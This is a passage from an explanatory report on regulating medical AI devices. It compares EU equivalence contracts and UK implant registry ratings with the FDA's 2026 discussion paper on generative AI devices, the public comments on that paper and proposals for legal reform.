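A company has little reason to sign a contract that opens its files to a competitor. A maker without a contract has to run its own study, which is expensive but gives buyers direct evidence. The contract requirement also favors companies with several products, which can compare a new one with an old one without another company's files. There appear to be no public figures on how many companies have signed such contracts.

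In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the regulation that would loosen its requirements for clinical evidence, so the contract rule may change.

The rule can already apply to AI, because European software used to inform decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm is in Class III. Under official guidance from 2020, makers should compare what the algorithms do and how well they perform, but need not show that the code is the same. Outside medicine, a buyer could apply the principle by rejecting a seller's claim to match another product unless the seller has read that product's test report. Most start-ups that say they "match" a leading model would not meet this condition, because they know only the model's published scores.

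### Rating implants by their results

British hospitals choose hip implants partly by how long earlier patients' implants lasted. In 2000 the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments set a benchmark that no more than 10% of hips should need revision within ten years, and in 2014 it cut this to 5%. The Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel (ODEP), a group of independent experts, rates each implant against the benchmark. A 10A* rating means that an implant has ten years of the strongest grade of evidence. Newer implants can earn ratings at three, five or seven years, so hospitals can see how much is known about each.

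Much of the evidence comes from the national registry, which found that about 13% of ASR hips had needed revision within five years. That is more than twice the rate now allowed at ten years. A rating of this kind does not depend on which predicate the maker cited, and it covers wear in the body, which DePuy's filings never compared.

But the evidence is available only after patients have received the implant, and about 93,000 people had an ASR by the time of the recall. A revision rate also misses some failures, because a patient who is in pain but too frail for another operation counts as a success.

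An AI product would have to be rated much faster. A vendor that releases a version every two months would go through 18 versions while earning a three-year rating, so the rating would describe how the vendor manages changes more than the version on sale. AI errors are also harder to track than second operations. A registry of stroke tools could count the strokes that a tool missed and doctors later confirmed, but before counting the message assistant's errors, someone would have to find the urgent messages it overlooked.

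Buying by rating gives sellers a reason to share their data. If hospitals preferred tools with a registry record, a vendor that refused would lose sales.

### The FDA's idea of testing AI like a doctor

A chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so even a large set of test cases covers little of what it might do. In August 2026 the FDA's device center published a discussion paper on such products. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical". The agency noted that nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet either, and suggested borrowing from the way medicine examines and supervises them.

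*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page for the paper, states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

The amount of evidence would depend on risk, which the paper measures by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Independence ranges from giving general information, to telling someone what to do, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. In two of the FDA's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though both only give information. An instruction still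 counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor".

The product would then go through benchmarks, which are standardized tests that don't involve patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its product.

| Area | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies without sending everyone to the hospital; staying within the intended use when users push against it; admitting uncertainty |
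| Clinical skill | Knowing current guidelines; asking the right follow-up questions; calculating doses; explaining things clearly |
| Consistency | Giving reliable answers when a question is repeated or reworded; working equally well across age groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Acting independently | Planning several steps; noticing when a tool has failed; stopping for human approval before doing something irreversible |

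The next step is what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, which has five methods, given here from least to most rigorous. The hospital could test its message assistant on old messages. It could also run the assistant on live messages without showing staff the results, which is known as shadow deployment. Actors could play patients and write to it, or clinicians could judge how it handles real cases. The last method is a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial, which the FDA says might not be necessary for every device.

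The tests would cover the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the foundation model alone, so a vendor could not pass by citing the model's score on a medical exam.

### A clinician as the reference

According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggested comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", instead of with an earlier product. This breaks the chain of comparisons between products, so a weak earlier product cannot lower the standard.

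Matching the median doctor is a much lower standard than matching a panel that discusses each case. A device that only matches the median doctor may be worse than half of all doctors, while a panel usually does better than its individual members. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also hasn't decided whether to use generalists or specialists. The right choice depends on whom the patient would otherwise see, just as the right comparison for metal hips was the ordinary hips patients would otherwise have received.

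The FDA might measure how well a clinician and the device perform together or how well the device performs alone, depending on the intended use. The median doctor's performance also changes over time. If most doctors come to rely on AI, their performance will partly reflect the products under test.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper skips the question of how to write design requirements for software with varied and changing outputs. Makers normally derive passing scores from their design requirements, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write them for such software. Lenz, who advises device makers on regulation, also thinks that "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are largely new names for checks they already do.

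Judging thousands of free-text answers takes a lot of experts' time. The FDA would accept another language model as the judge if it is independent of the product's maker and the developer of the product's underlying model. But when errors are rare, even an accurate judge can greatly overstate the error rate. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them seriously wrong, and the judge is right 95% of the time. It will flag 95 of the wrong answers and 495 good ones, so the product's error rate will appear to be 5.9% instead of 1%. Clinicians can still use the judge to reduce the number of answers they read from 10,000 to 590, but the five errors it missed will go unnoticed unless they also check a sample of the rest.

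The FDA is also considering letting qualified outside organizations maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If the FDA published the scores from a common test, buyers could use them to compare products. Keeping the questions secret would matter even more than in a hospital's own test, because every developer would want to train on them.

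### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterward. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in the outputs.

Innolitics strongly supports trading a study before sale for monitoring afterward. It argues that such a study describes one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and costs money that a small company may not have. Monitoring, it says, covers the versions and patients that come later, and any serious maker would do it anyway. The firm sells this kind of work, but its point about studies before sale fits Epic's first sepsis model, whose reported accuracy did not hold up at Michigan.

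The argument is weaker for rare, serious errors. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and an update doubles the rate to 1%. If clinicians review 100 answers a month, they should find about 12 dangerous ones in a year instead of six. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the change about a third of the time, and the chatbot would have been giving worse advice all year. To have the same chance of catching the change within a month, clinicians would need to review about 1,200 answers that month.

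Monitoring also works only if somebody acts on the results. Lenz writes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring, though not for testing before sale.

### Confidential files on foundation models

A device maker that builds on another company's model may know little about it. The FDA proposes a voluntary master file, in which the developer would describe the model's architecture, training data, known failures in health care and plans for announcing updates. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and a device maker could refer to it with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A manufacturer of gel capsules can tell the agency what is in them without telling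 the drug company that uses them.

A master file resembles the European contract for access to a rival's file, except that only the regulator reads it. That makes developers more willing to share, but buyers are no better able to check the product. A master file would also not authorize the model for any use, so each device maker would still have to test its own product.

The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medicine is a small part of most large AI companies' business. A hospital group or device maker with enough purchasing power could create that incentive by choosing only models that have a file.

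The file would help with model changes only if the developer kept its promise to announce them. The FDA is considering a range of controls for model changes, from a note in the maker's quality records to advance authorization, and predetermined change control plans are one option. It also asks how makers should detect changes their supplier has not announced. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

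### What the comments said

Comments closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* puts the number at more than 500 and describes the advice as widely varied.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers, AI developers and health systems, among others, liked the idea of measuring risk in two ways but thought the categories were so vague that two makers could place similar products differently. It also worried that a small difference in wording could lead to a much heavier burden, and that companies would therefore design products to avoid the heavier category rather than to reduce risk. It asked the FDA for worked examples and for assurance that the grid would not in effect become a new classification system.

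The Chamber also objected to the word "competency". It wants makers to show that a product can do specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and to state where the product is unreliable. A general score could suggest abilities the product lacks. This criticism is reasonable, and buyers have the same interest. But the FDA's ten elements are already fairly specific and depend on the intended use, so the disagreement may be mostly about the word.

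Groups representing hospitals and doctors were more concerned with who would be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want makers to answer for safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, called for oversight in proportion to risk. In a letter listed by Targeted News Service, the American College of Radiology urged monitoring in clinical use and controls that depend on the context.

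The dispute over monitoring began before the paper. MedTech Dive reported that, in comments on an earlier FDA request, a device makers' association argued that models that don't change on their own may not need monitoring after sale, while hospitals said monitoring was the manufacturers' job. Neither position is enough, because the sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals using the same software. Someone has to measure it at each hospital, and only the hospital has the patients' records, but the manufacturer could pay for the work and supply the tools.

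Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should release products that keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

Some of the most widely used products may fall outside the scheme. Covington points out that the paper does not settle which generative tools count as medical devices. General chatbots that people ask about their health mostly do not count, though patient advocates would like the FDA to oversee them too.

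It is unclear whether the FDA has cleared a generative device. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that it has not, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which got a 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for software that talks with patients through a language model while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. Both could be right if the FDA does not count a product as generative when the language model handles only the conversation. If so, a maker could get a chatbot-like product cleared by comparison with an earlier product while the agency is still discussing the alternative to comparison.

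The FDA does not appear to have published draft guidance since the comments closed. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance only years later. However, it authorized the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had written them into law.

### Changing the law

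Testing software as though it were a doctor raises the question of who licenses it. American states license doctors, and federal law bars the FDA from interfering with the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing system for medical AI in JAMA in 2026, and the FDA's paper cites their proposal.

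In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt went further, arguing that companies should not be allowed to sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a new federal agency had approved them, much as the FDA approves drugs. Under a drug-style system, the seller has to show in controlled trials that the product benefits patients. That would fix the most basic flaw of the 510(k), that the FDA can clear a device for matching a predicate nobody has shown to work.

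Requiring drug-style trials for all AI devices would be enormously expensive. The FDA approves about 50 entirely new drugs a year, but it clears hundreds of AI devices, hardly any of which have an outcome study. A drug also stays the same molecule for decades, whereas a three-year trial of AI software would test a version that the company had long since replaced. Drug-style trials make most sense for the few products that act on their own or could do serious harm, and whose makers can keep them stable.

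Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) that the FDA should check developers' competence and procedures before sale, rely more on evidence from actual use, and share information so that hospitals and insurers could also evaluate algorithms. Harrison.ai's petition asked for something similar but would have given outsiders much less information. The FDA's reasons for refusing the petition also apply to Price's proposed check on developers, since a competent company can still test its next product badly.

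Congress could also create a separate center for medical AI within the FDA, alongside those for drugs, biological products and devices. The office that wrote the August paper belongs to the device center and has to apply device law, which normally requires a predicate for a new product of moderate risk. If Kim is right that device law misclassifies software, a new center would need its own legal test as well as its own staff. In a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association complained that the 510(k) process limits how many uses a company can seek clearance for at a time. A new law could let a company submit fifty findings together, each with its own evidence.

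Industry has tended to resist such changes. When the FDA held a meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The FDA can make some of these changes without Congress. The De Novo route already lets it judge a new type of device on its own evidence and write the rules for later ones, so it could use the first generative device to set a published standard for the rest. Under present law, that first device could then serve as a predicate.
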